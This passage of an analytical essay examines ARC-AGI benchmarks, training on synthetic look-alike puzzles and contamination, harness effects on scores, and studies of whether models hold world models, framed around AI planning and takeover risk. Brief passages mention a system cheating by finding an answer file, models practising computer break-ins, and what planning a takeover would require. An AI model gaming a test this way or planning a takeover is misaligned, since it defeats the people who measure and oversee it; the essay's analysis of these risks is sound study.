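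Familiarity with the format gives a milder advantage. A system that has seen many of the public puzzles doesn't have to work out that the digits stand for colours, that the answer is another grid, or that shapes often fall, reflect or fill a gap. People who take the test get some of this help too, and ARC Prize publishes the training puzzles partly to provide it. The o3 preview had at least this advantage.

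Training on generated look-alikes does more damage, because it works even if every hidden puzzle stays hidden. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could do it with a loop of four steps:

1. A model generates new puzzles in the style of the public ones. From the falling cells above, it might make puzzles in which the cells rise, slide left, or stop when they hit a wall.
2. The model tries to solve them, writing out its reasoning.
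3. A program checks the answers. This is cheap, because a grid is either exactly right or wrong.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the improved model starts again at step 1.

The loop can produce millions of puzzles. Only a limited number of simple things can happen on a coloured grid, so with enough practice puzzles, almost any hidden one will resemble something the model has already solved. Its rule may be unique, but it will be built from familiar ideas. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, says that every concept in the public evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles, and exploits this with a small model that trains from scratch in an hour and a half. In Chollet's formula, the loop makes $E$ enormous and $GD$ small, so the score no longer measures what he wanted it to.

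This kind of training works: NVARC, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest with a fairly small model and a large supply of synthetic puzzles, and did so openly and within the rules. It is much less clear whether the training teaches models only to solve these puzzles or gives them a more general skill at finding rules. Developers train reasoning models on mathematics and programming in much the same way, and those models are widely considered useful. ARC Prize thinks such models reason well only in areas their training covers, while people can reason well about things they know little about. To find out whether the skill is general, someone would have to give the models rule-finding problems that look nothing like ARC puzzles.

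The change from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 was a partial experiment of this sort. Scores fell steeply for OpenAI's models and for small specialised models. Vakde's, for example, fell from 44% to 7%. This would be expected if the systems had learned the kinds of rules used in the first set and little else. But people also take ten times as long to solve the new puzzles, so part of the fall must come from their greater difficulty.

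Finally, people who know the test can tune a system for it. People who had studied the puzzles wrote the 2020 winner's operations by hand. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network, which searches for short rules with the help of pattern-matchers. Case and Danger designed these pattern-matchers around core knowledge, so much of the insight into what the puzzles are like came from them. The program solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, for \$0.000035 per puzzle.

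A harness can carry the same kind of knowledge. The company Poetiq wrote software that makes Gemini 3 Pro propose solutions, check them against the examples and revise them. The model's score on ARC-AGI-2 went from 31% to 54%, and the cost from \$0.81 to \$31 per puzzle. Checking a guess against the examples is sensible in any field, but Chollet and colleagues note that the harnesses they had seen so far were specific to one domain. (A system that cheats during the test, for instance by finding the answer file, is a different problem from contamination, because the advantage doesn't come from training.)

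### What Gemini 3's colour code proves

In late 2025, ARC Prize found a sign that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had learned about the puzzles in training. While solving one, the model wrote in its reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The prompt contained only arrays of digits, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours, yet the model's colours matched the official scheme, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

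This is very unlikely to be luck. Even if the model had known the ten colours and assigned them at random, it would have matched both digits correctly only one time in ninety. So the model had learned the ARC colour scheme in training, and it recognised an ARC puzzle from the format of the data alone.

It proves nothing about the hidden puzzles, since the public ones use the same colours. It also doesn't show that Google ran a loop like the one above. The colour scheme appears in public code, papers and blog posts about a famous test, so a model trained on much of the web would probably learn it without anyone intending it. ARC Prize (2025) said it could not tell whether the overfitting was deliberate or incidental.

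The colour code also doesn't show how much the training helped. Knowing that 3 is green doesn't help a model solve the puzzle with the falling cells, because the rule is the same whatever the digits stand for. It matters only as a sign that the model may have learned other, more useful things from the same source. ARC Prize thinks that it did, and that this helps models solve the puzzles, but says it isn't sure by how much. The suspicion is reasonable, because the loop is easy to run and four leading developers now report ARC-AGI scores when they release a model, which gives them a motive. But nobody outside these companies has measured the size of the effect.

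### Methods of detection and their weaknesses

A common check for memorisation compares a system's scores on public and hidden test items, because a system that has memorised the public ones should do worse on the hidden ones. The check misses training on look-alike items, which raises both scores if the two sets are similar. It is also imprecise when the sets are small. In the 2025 contest, for example, Guillermo Barbadillo scored 11.94% on the semi-private puzzles used for ARC Prize's running standings, but 6.53% on the private puzzles used for the final ranking.

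That looks like a collapse, but it amounts to about 14 puzzles against 8. For two sets of $n = 120$ puzzles and an average success rate $p$ of about 9%, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} \approx 3.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

so chance alone would produce a gap of this size about one time in seven. There may be a real effect underneath. The ARChitects and the third-placed team, MindsAI, also dropped, by 0.4 and 2.8 points. Contestants sent in 15,154 entries that year, and a team that keeps whichever version scores best will slowly fit its program to the semi-private puzzles without ever seeing them.

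Testers can also write fresh items, which avoids the problem of leaks as long as the items stay secret, but this is slow and expensive. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize recruited over 400 people to check that humans could solve the puzzles. Fresh puzzles may also be of the same kind as the old ones. If the writers draw on the same stock of ideas, training on similar puzzles will cover the new ones too. The foundation has concluded that hidden sets must differ in kind from anything public, and it built ARC-AGI-3 on that principle.

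An easier method is to test the system on material that appeared after its training data ends. ARC-AGI-2 briefly allowed this by accident. OpenAI released o3 weeks after the puzzles came out, so the model could have had little or no practice on them, and its 3% is probably the score least affected by practice among leading models. The puzzles were no longer new when later models were trained. The method also relies on developers to report truthfully when their data ends, including the data for later stages of training. New material also often resembles old material. For example, a problem from this year's mathematics competition may need the same trick as one from ten years ago.

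Testers could also disguise ARC puzzles by replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols, much as researchers scrambled the names in planning problems. But a strong model may recognize these disguised puzzles too, because a grid with a few worked examples is as distinctive as Blocksworld.

The most convincing evidence would come from training two otherwise identical models, one with ARC-like puzzles and one without, and comparing their scores. For the largest models, only their developers could do this, and none has published such a comparison. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is close to a tiny version of the model trained without ARC-like puzzles. It is a network with 76,000 adjustable numbers that starts from scratch on every puzzle and learns only from the examples in that puzzle. Practice on other puzzles can't have raised its scores, though its designers knew the test. It solves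 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 4% in ARC-AGI-2, so some of the puzzles can be solved without practice on others.

### False alarms and dismissed warnings

Contamination can only raise a score, so it makes high scores hard to interpret. If a system does badly even after practising for a test, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability, provided that the system was trying and the testers gave it a fair chance.

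Training on similar puzzles can make a high score much weaker evidence of ability. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a new model can find rules in unfamiliar situations, and that models with this ability score high 95% of the time. If models without it score high only 5% of the time, a high score raises the probability that the new model has the ability from 10% to 68%. If training on similar puzzles increases that 5% to 50%, a high score raises the probability only to 17%.

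A warning system that treats every high score as an alarm will now produce mostly false alarms. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-2 contest, close to what Claude Opus 4.5 had scored a year earlier. Nobody would expect a network that small to plan anything outside the puzzles.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss every high score. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argues that once there is a target and a prize, laboratories will optimise until they reach the target, and that this doesn't mean AI thinks like a human. That caution is right in general, but it can be raised against any high score on any well-known test, and outsiders can rarely refute it because they don't know what the training data contained. Someone who relies on it will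 dismiss real warnings along with false ones.

The o3 preview's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 did not prove human-like reasoning, as o3's 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles showed five months later. But the score wasn't only a product of those 300 training puzzles. It was also an early sign of a new kind of system, the reasoning model, and within a year these models had become good enough at programming to change how software companies work.

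Takeover risk also depends on whether training could cover the dangerous task itself. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that current methods can automate a field if the model has enough knowledge of it and there is an exact way to check its answers. Breaking into a computer meets both conditions, so a developer could train a model on millions of practice break-ins, and having practised would not make the model any less dangerous. But there is no exact way to check a model's predictions of how a government would react to a takeover attempt.

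## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. Players get no instructions, so they must work out the rules and what counts as winning by acting and watching what happens. At launch, the best language model scored 0.5%. A little over five months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, though it scored only 62.7% in a version of the test that gave it less help remembering what it had learned.

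### Inside one game

ARC Prize calls each game an environment. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, which language models receive as text. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo key, and a click on any cell. The effects of these actions differ from game to game. Nothing moves between turns, so taking longer to think is no disadvantage. At launch, the instructions for language models began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and the rest only explained how to reply.

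One of the public environments is labeled only cd82, because a descriptive name might reveal something about the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains the solution. One key rotates a container, and another dips it in paint. The target is a pattern in the top-left corner, but the player has to guess this. To win, the player rotates the container the right way and then dips it, so that the paint reproduces the pattern. Someone who only presses keys and notes what changes will learn what each key does, but not what the goal is.

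*ARC-AGI-3* divides the work into four parts: exploring the environment, building a model of how it behaves, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it. PlanBench tests only the last part.

Each environment has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels add new elements that the player must combine with earlier ones. In ar25, for example, the first level involves mirrored movement, and in the second the player can also move the line of reflection. Solutions also get longer, from fewer than 5 actions in the first level of vc33 to about 50 in the sixth.

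### Rules meant to keep the games new

The designers could use only core knowledge, such as how solid objects behave, simple geometry, gravity, and the idea that some things pursue goals. They banned letters, numbers, pictures of recognisable things such as keys and flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make the games unlike existing video games.

To keep the environments different from one another, they compared the programs that would solve them. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the lengths of two programs that each solve one environment, and $L_{12}$ the length of a single program that solves both. The environments are probably too similar if

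$$L_{12} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(L_1 + L_2)$$

This test is lenient because it excludes near-copies but still allows two environments to share most of their mechanics. Suppose each program has 100 lines, and 80 of them do the same job in both environments. A joint program needs those 80 lines once and the other 20 from each, which makes 120. That is only 40% shorter than the 200 lines of the two separate programs, so the pair would pass.

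The designers also ran automated players that chose actions at random, to exclude games that luck can solve. They required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts and fail every level after the tutorial in a run of a million steps. They were less strict about tutorials, and random play beats the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts.

Cleverer search methods are harder to exclude. ARC Prize ran a preview contest in 2025 with three hidden games. The winning entry, a small neural network, learned to predict which actions would change the screen and then tried those. It scored 12.58% by exploring as much as it could and relying on chance to find a winning combination. The finished test discourages this kind of exploration mainly by counting moves.

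ARC Prize published only 25 of the 135 environments. It uses 55 semi-private ones to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its contest. The hidden environments share few mechanics with the public ones. Training on imitations of the public games should therefore help much less than the same approach did with ARC-AGI-2, although a developer could still train a model on a wide range of invented puzzle games.

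It isn't clear whether the public or the semi-private set is harder. The paper describes the hidden environments as much more difficult for both humans and AI, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public ones as harder than the semi-private ones. Model scores in the official harness are also mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public set (13.3%) than on the semi-private set (7.8%), but Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower (0.25% against 0.5%). Either way, scores on the two sets aren't comparable.

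### Scoring by the number of moves

The test measures action efficiency, which is how few moves a player needs to solve an environment on first contact, compared with humans. Only moves in the game count, and a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. The score for a completed level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the player took and $h$ is the human baseline. An unfinished level scores zero. Because of the square, a player that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

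The paper's formula applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a score of up to 1.32, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's current documentation both give 1.15 as the maximum. A player reaches that maximum with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, so a player slightly better than the baseline can get the same score as a far better one.

The score for an environment is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 counts twice, and so on. Take a simplified environment with five levels. A player completes the first two at human efficiency, needs twice the human number of actions for the next two, and never solves the last. The score is

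$$\frac{1(1) + 2(1) + 3(0.25) + 4(0.25) + 5(0)}{1+2+3+4+5} = \frac{4.75}{15} \approx 32\%$$

Without the squaring it would be 43%. The score for an environment also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15, or 67%. This stops a player from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. The overall score is the average across environments.

### What "humans score 100%" means

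ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the environments. It tested each environment on about ten members of the public in San Francisco who had never seen it, and kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The 100% figure therefore means that every game can be solved by some people, though most people can't solve all of them.

Human results vary a lot between games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all 10 people who tried r11l completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35. Its figures for the 25 public environments add up to 145 completions of the whole game in 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same games that the average tester would score 48%.

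The human baseline $h$ also leaves out the people who failed. For each level, ARC Prize ranks those who completed it by their number of actions and takes the upper median, which is third place if four or five people finished. Until April 2026 it used the second-best player's number of actions, which meant that one player's lucky early choice could set a standard that nobody else could match.

In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", because the metric guarantees high human scores and penalizes anything below them. This is a fair criticism of the headline, since an average person would score well below 100%. But the formula can't explain the low AI scores. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. A model that finished every level just inside this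 limit would score 4%, so the models at launch must have left most of the levels unsolved.

### From under 1% to saturation

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every developer, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing memory, so the model can also keep its private reasoning from one move to the next. All scores in this table are for the semi-private environments.

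| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the standard-harness scores for November from posts by Zvi Mowshowitz. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the two highest November scores without naming the harness, but they are too high to come from the standard one. The same page lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%, so the best models from three developers now score above 97%, and the test is no longer useful for comparing them.

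Part of the rise from 7.8% to 99.9% came from changing the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the benchmark supports only the standard-harness figure. The standard-harness score still rose eightfold in eight weeks. Scores from March are slightly less comparable because ARC Prize later rewrote its prompt to invite models more explicitly to carry notes forward. It mentioned the change in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, when that model scored 1.5%.

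Many smaller models still fail at ARC-AGI-3. In November, Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 92.5% and 7.8%. Either finding a rule from given examples is a different skill from discovering rules by acting, or the models had learned to solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in a way that doesn't carry over to games. Under either explanation, a good score on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence that a model will do well on ARC-AGI-3.

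Training on similar games may explain some of the rise, as it probably did for the earlier puzzles. Anthropic has not explained why Opus 5 improved so much. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that independent tests suggested narrower gains and calls targeted training a plausible cause. OpenAI studied the public games closely before it released GPT-6.

Leaks are possible too, as with the earlier semi-private puzzles, although developers agree not to keep the games. Scores on the 55 fully private environments would help rule this out, but ARC Prize reserves those for its contest.

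### The dispute over the harness

In July, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on a set of small puzzle games. It blamed two features of the official harness. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans or insights behind them. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model also lost track of what it had tried.

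OpenAI's own products retain the reasoning. They also summarise conversations that grow too long, which OpenAI calls compaction, instead of cutting them off. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly three times as high on the public set and wrote about a sixth as much text. This table covers only the public set.

| Player | Harness | Public-set score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None beyond the official one | 0.25% |
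| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agentica, by the company Symbolica | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with reasoning retained and compaction | 38.3% |
| Average human tester | – | 48% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| Tycho | Its own | 100% |

Symbolica (2026) published its result on 25 March, when the best official score was 0.5%. Tycho is an entry by Lehmann and colleagues on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. In Tycho, a model plays the game and can have another component write a program that simulates the game.

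ARC Prize keeps such results off its official leaderboard partly because the people who build these systems can study the public games, so some of the intelligence behind a score may come from them rather than the system. As an extreme case, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

Gains from a special harness may also not carry over to other games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness using three of the public environments. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of tr87, an environment they hadn't seen, but stayed at 0% on bp35. ARC Prize holds that a truly general AI shouldn't need outside help to approach a new task.

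OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, were not designed for these games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said that harnesses built for the benchmark are off limits, but that general settings available to every customer are fair. He acknowledged that developers would then be using different settings, and thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly. The article's headline compares OpenAI's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the first score is from the public games and the second is from the hidden games.

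OpenAI has the better argument where risk is concerned. Evaluators who want to know what an AI system could do should test it with the memory features its users already have, although a shared minimal harness is useful for comparing models from different developers. A low score caused by forgetting shouldn't reassure anyone when a developer can fix the problem by changing two settings.

Astra's results support the same conclusion. Across six levels of reasoning effort, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the adapter raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. That setting presumably left little or no private reasoning to preserve, so most of the improvement probably came from better handling of the game's history.

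The run that scored 99.9% with the better harness cost \$18,817, or about \$340 per environment, while the best standard run cost \$26,098. ARC Prize paid its human testers about \$13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

The harness records every move and any reasoning the model reveals, so ARC Prize could study where earlier models went wrong. It examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private set. AI tools compared the models' reasoning in the public games with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

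Most often, a model learned what an action did but not how to use it to solve the game. In cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. But it never concluded that it should rotate the container before dipping it to copy the pattern, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook the environments for games they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as the arcade game Breakout and used its moves to test rules that didn't apply. At other times the models mistook environments for Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Sokoban. Earlier models had relied on familiar surface features in a similar way, and did worse on planning problems when researchers changed the names in them.

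Some runs went wrong after an early success. In ka59, Opus 4.7 solved the first level in 37 actions using the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept a version of this theory and never recovered. Solving one level therefore doesn't show that a model has understood the game.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but kept proposing alternatives. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect, then went on to suggest Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

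The harness may have caused some of this confusion, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move will find it hard to stick to a theory. OpenAI attributed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's similar confusion to this loss. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the official runs, so ARC Prize took its explanations from separate runs that prompted it to describe its thinking.

### What Astra did differently

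GPT-6 Astra kept unusually precise notes. In s5i5, a game with several mechanisms that grow and shrink, it invented a shorthand that named each mechanism by its colour number. One of its plans read `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`. It also noted where to click to operate each mechanism. In wa30, it tracked where the player was, which way they faced and what they were carrying. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely and at greater length.

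These notes contain most of what LeCun says a planner needs: the state of the world, what each action would change, and a sequence of actions leading to the goal. Opus 4.7 had found some of the same kinds of facts in cd82 but never turned them into a plan.

Astra went further in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for combat and one to model the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. A system that tries out routes in such a program before moving is doing counterfactual simulation in code that a person can read.

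Other developers had already built systems around this idea. Sergey Rodionov's entry, baseline1, scored 99% on the public set in July for \$400. It wrote a simulation of each game in Python, checked it, and used it to plan. Faisal reports that the first milestone prize in the contest, where programs must run without outside help, went to Tufa Labs for a small open model that also plays by writing and running Python. This approach resembles the division of labour that Kambhampati's group had proposed, except that the model writes the simulator as well as the plan.

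The notes and programs aren't conclusive evidence of what happens inside the network. Astra might solve some games without anything we could properly call an internal world model, and a high score alone can't rule that out.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize found that once leading models understand how a game works, they usually play about as efficiently as humans. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after learning to finish the games.

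The result shows that Astra needs less experience of an unfamiliar environment than most people use, which would be an advantage wherever each attempt is expensive or risky. It doesn't quite show that Astra learns faster than people, because the score doesn't depend on how long a model thinks, and a model can reason at length before each move. The human testers had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and earned \$5 for each one they solved, regardless of how many moves they took. Many probably pressed keys to see what would happen, because that was quicker than thinking.

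Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist who has long criticised claims about AI progress, found the result "extraordinarily vindicating", according to a quotation posted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion. Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI systems need symbolic world models, and Astra wrote them. But the people he had argued against could draw the opposite lesson, because nobody is known to have built a separate symbolic component into Astra, and a trained neural network seems to have invented the notation when it was useful.

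### How far the result reaches

ARC Prize called Astra's score a major milestone but declined to call the model artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove it. It also pointed out that the environments are small and deterministic, have fixed rules and goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

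Within those limits, the result undermines the claim that current AI systems can't plan when the rules are unfamiliar. Astra had to discover the rules, infer the goal and find a sequence of moves in games that their designers had tried to make unlike any existing game. Training on other puzzle games may have helped, but Astra still had to work out how each hidden game worked. The standard-harness scores show that it can lose this ability when it can't keep track of what it has learned, but a user has no reason to run it that way.

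Planning in these games is still far simpler than planning a takeover. Human testers who solved a game typically needed about eight minutes, so the plans are short. The rules don't change while the player is learning them, and an action has the same effect each time. Some games include guards and patrols, but these follow fixed rules, whereas people would look for ways to stop a takeover once they noticed it. Players can also learn by failing, because they can restart a level and, in many games, undo a move. That would be difficult for a system whose plan had to work on the first real attempt.

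## Tests of the world model itself

ARC-AGI-3 measures whether a player can finish a game, not whether it can predict what the game will do. A commuter who has memorised a thousand routes may get home as reliably as one who knows the map, and a test that only counts arrivals can't distinguish them. With Astra, there were also symbolic notes to examine, but most tests produce only a score, and well-trained habits might produce the same score as a world model.

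*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of why checking that a program's moves are legal doesn't show whether it tracks the state of the board. In the paper's version of Connect Four, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are so rarely full.

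### When success requires a world model

Success at a wide enough range of tasks is harder to explain by habit. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent that succeeds often enough at many multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment.

Their theorem assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees which state it is in. From a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the harbour and then boarding the ferry, or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth, $n$, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The failure rate $\delta$ compares the agent with the best possible one. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent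 achieves each goal up to depth $n$ at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

The proof recovers the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a bus from the station reaches the harbour in time for the ferry with probability $p = 0.8$. A researcher gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: turn left first and then catch the ferry at most $k$ times in 50 trips, or turn right first and then catch it more than $k$ times.

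To succeed, the agent must choose the likelier alternative, but it never has to state a probability. If $k$ is 20, it should turn right, because it will probably catch the ferry about 40 times. If $k$ is 48, it should turn left. The researcher raises $k$ one step at a time and notes where the agent switches. A perfect agent switches at about 40, and 40 out of 50 is 0.8, the probability of catching the ferry. The researcher can recover the whole world model by repeating this for every state, action and outcome.

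An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, but if it were far off, it would fail too often to meet the assumption. The estimate $\hat{p}$ therefore satisfies

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Fifty trips make a goal of depth 101, with one sub-goal for the first turn and two for each trip. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the largest possible error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(0.8)(0.2)}{(100)(0.9)}} \approx 0.06$$

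or 6 percentage points. For goals of depth 401, it falls to 3 points. An agent that is only half as successful as the best possible one at depth 101 still gives an estimate within 8 points. Even an agent that is only a tenth as successful gives one within 6 points, if it keeps that up for goals of depth 901.

The bound is less informative about rare events. If $p$ is 1%, the error for the agent in the worked example could be 1.5 percentage points, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. A planner with only one attempt may need to know about such events. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that only pursues goals it can reach with its next action needn't have learned any of the probabilities, so it takes long goals to show that an agent has a world model.

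Richens and colleagues point out that they prove only that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A gigantic table listing the right action for every situation and goal would also satisfy the theorem without simulating anything. But a system that succeeds at a wide range of long goals in such an environment must have learned something about what its actions lead to.

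### Where the assumptions fail

A language model acting in the open world breaks most of these assumptions. People change their behaviour when they notice what it is doing, so the probabilities don't stay fixed. Some changes are irreversible, such as losing access to a computer network, whereas the proof relies on goals that bring the agent back to the same state dozens of times. $\delta$ is also hard to measure, because it applies to every goal in the class while a benchmark gives an average over a sample of tasks, and because nobody knows how well the best possible agent would do in the open world.

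Some of these gaps may not matter much. Richens and colleagues trained an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals of every depth, which violated the assumption about $\delta$, but they could still recover the probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank as the agent mastered longer goals.

The original theorem also covers only agents that never act at random, while language models usually choose their words partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to randomised agents whose failure rate is below one half, and to agents that see only part of their environment. The second extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to hidden states and the agent could achieve a goal without knowing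 that it had. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent can see, it may succeed without knowing the underlying world. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about what a real system knows of the facts hidden from it.

### Good directions from a bad map

A system can do one task very well with much less than a full world model. Vafa and colleagues trained small networks of the same type as language models on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes altered to imitate traffic, and one from random walks.

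All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Given a new pair of places, they produced a valid route at least 96% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. The researchers could also work out the current intersection from the activity inside each network in over 90% of cases.

The researchers then tested whether the networks treated the city consistently. If two journeys have reached the same intersection and have the same destination, a network should allow the same onward routes for both. The network trained on shortest routes did this only 10% of the time. The one trained on random walks did it 50% of the time, but the street map reconstructed from its routes still had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a much more accurate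 map, so occasional slips don't explain these flaws.

The detour test showed that this could matter in practice. At each turn, with a set probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with a random legal one that kept the destination reachable.

| Training data | Same continuations from the same place | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of a detour per turn | 10% chance | 75% chance |
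|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of journeys that long would include one, and about a third failed. A single detour was apparently enough to make almost any journey fail, even though the network had found nearly perfect routes when there were no detours.

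The network trained on random walks handled detours far better, although it had failed half of the consistency checks. Either a partly wrong map is good enough for most detours, or the checks were too strict. The researchers counted a continuation as possible if the network gave each step a probability above 1%, and the result can depend on that threshold. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a method based on adversarial sequences, partly to avoid such thresholds.

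The same pattern appeared in the board game Othello. A network trained on artificial games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. In both cases, the networks learned the structure better from varied, often pointless examples than from skilful ones. Training a model on a wide range of situations may therefore give it a better world model than training it only on expert behaviour.

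Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed all the seats. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it was consistent only 21% of the time about which further statements could be true.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

A year later, some of the same researchers tried a different method. A system that has learned how a domain works should be able to use that knowledge on a new task after only a few examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the positions of planets in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet,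 which depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The network predicted forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got nonsense such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems. With a comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law.

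The comparison is partly unfair because a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could learn little about that mass from the positions. This may explain some of its errors in the size of the force, but it does little to explain why none of the formulas contained the inverse square of the distance.

Vafa and colleagues found a likely explanation for such failures in Othello. When they trained a network to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, yet the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The network had kept enough information about the board to choose a legal move, which was all its original training required.

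These studies show that a network can get near-perfect results on a task while its world model is badly wrong outside that task. The networks were small and specialised, so the studies don't show whether the leading models of late 2026 have the same weakness.

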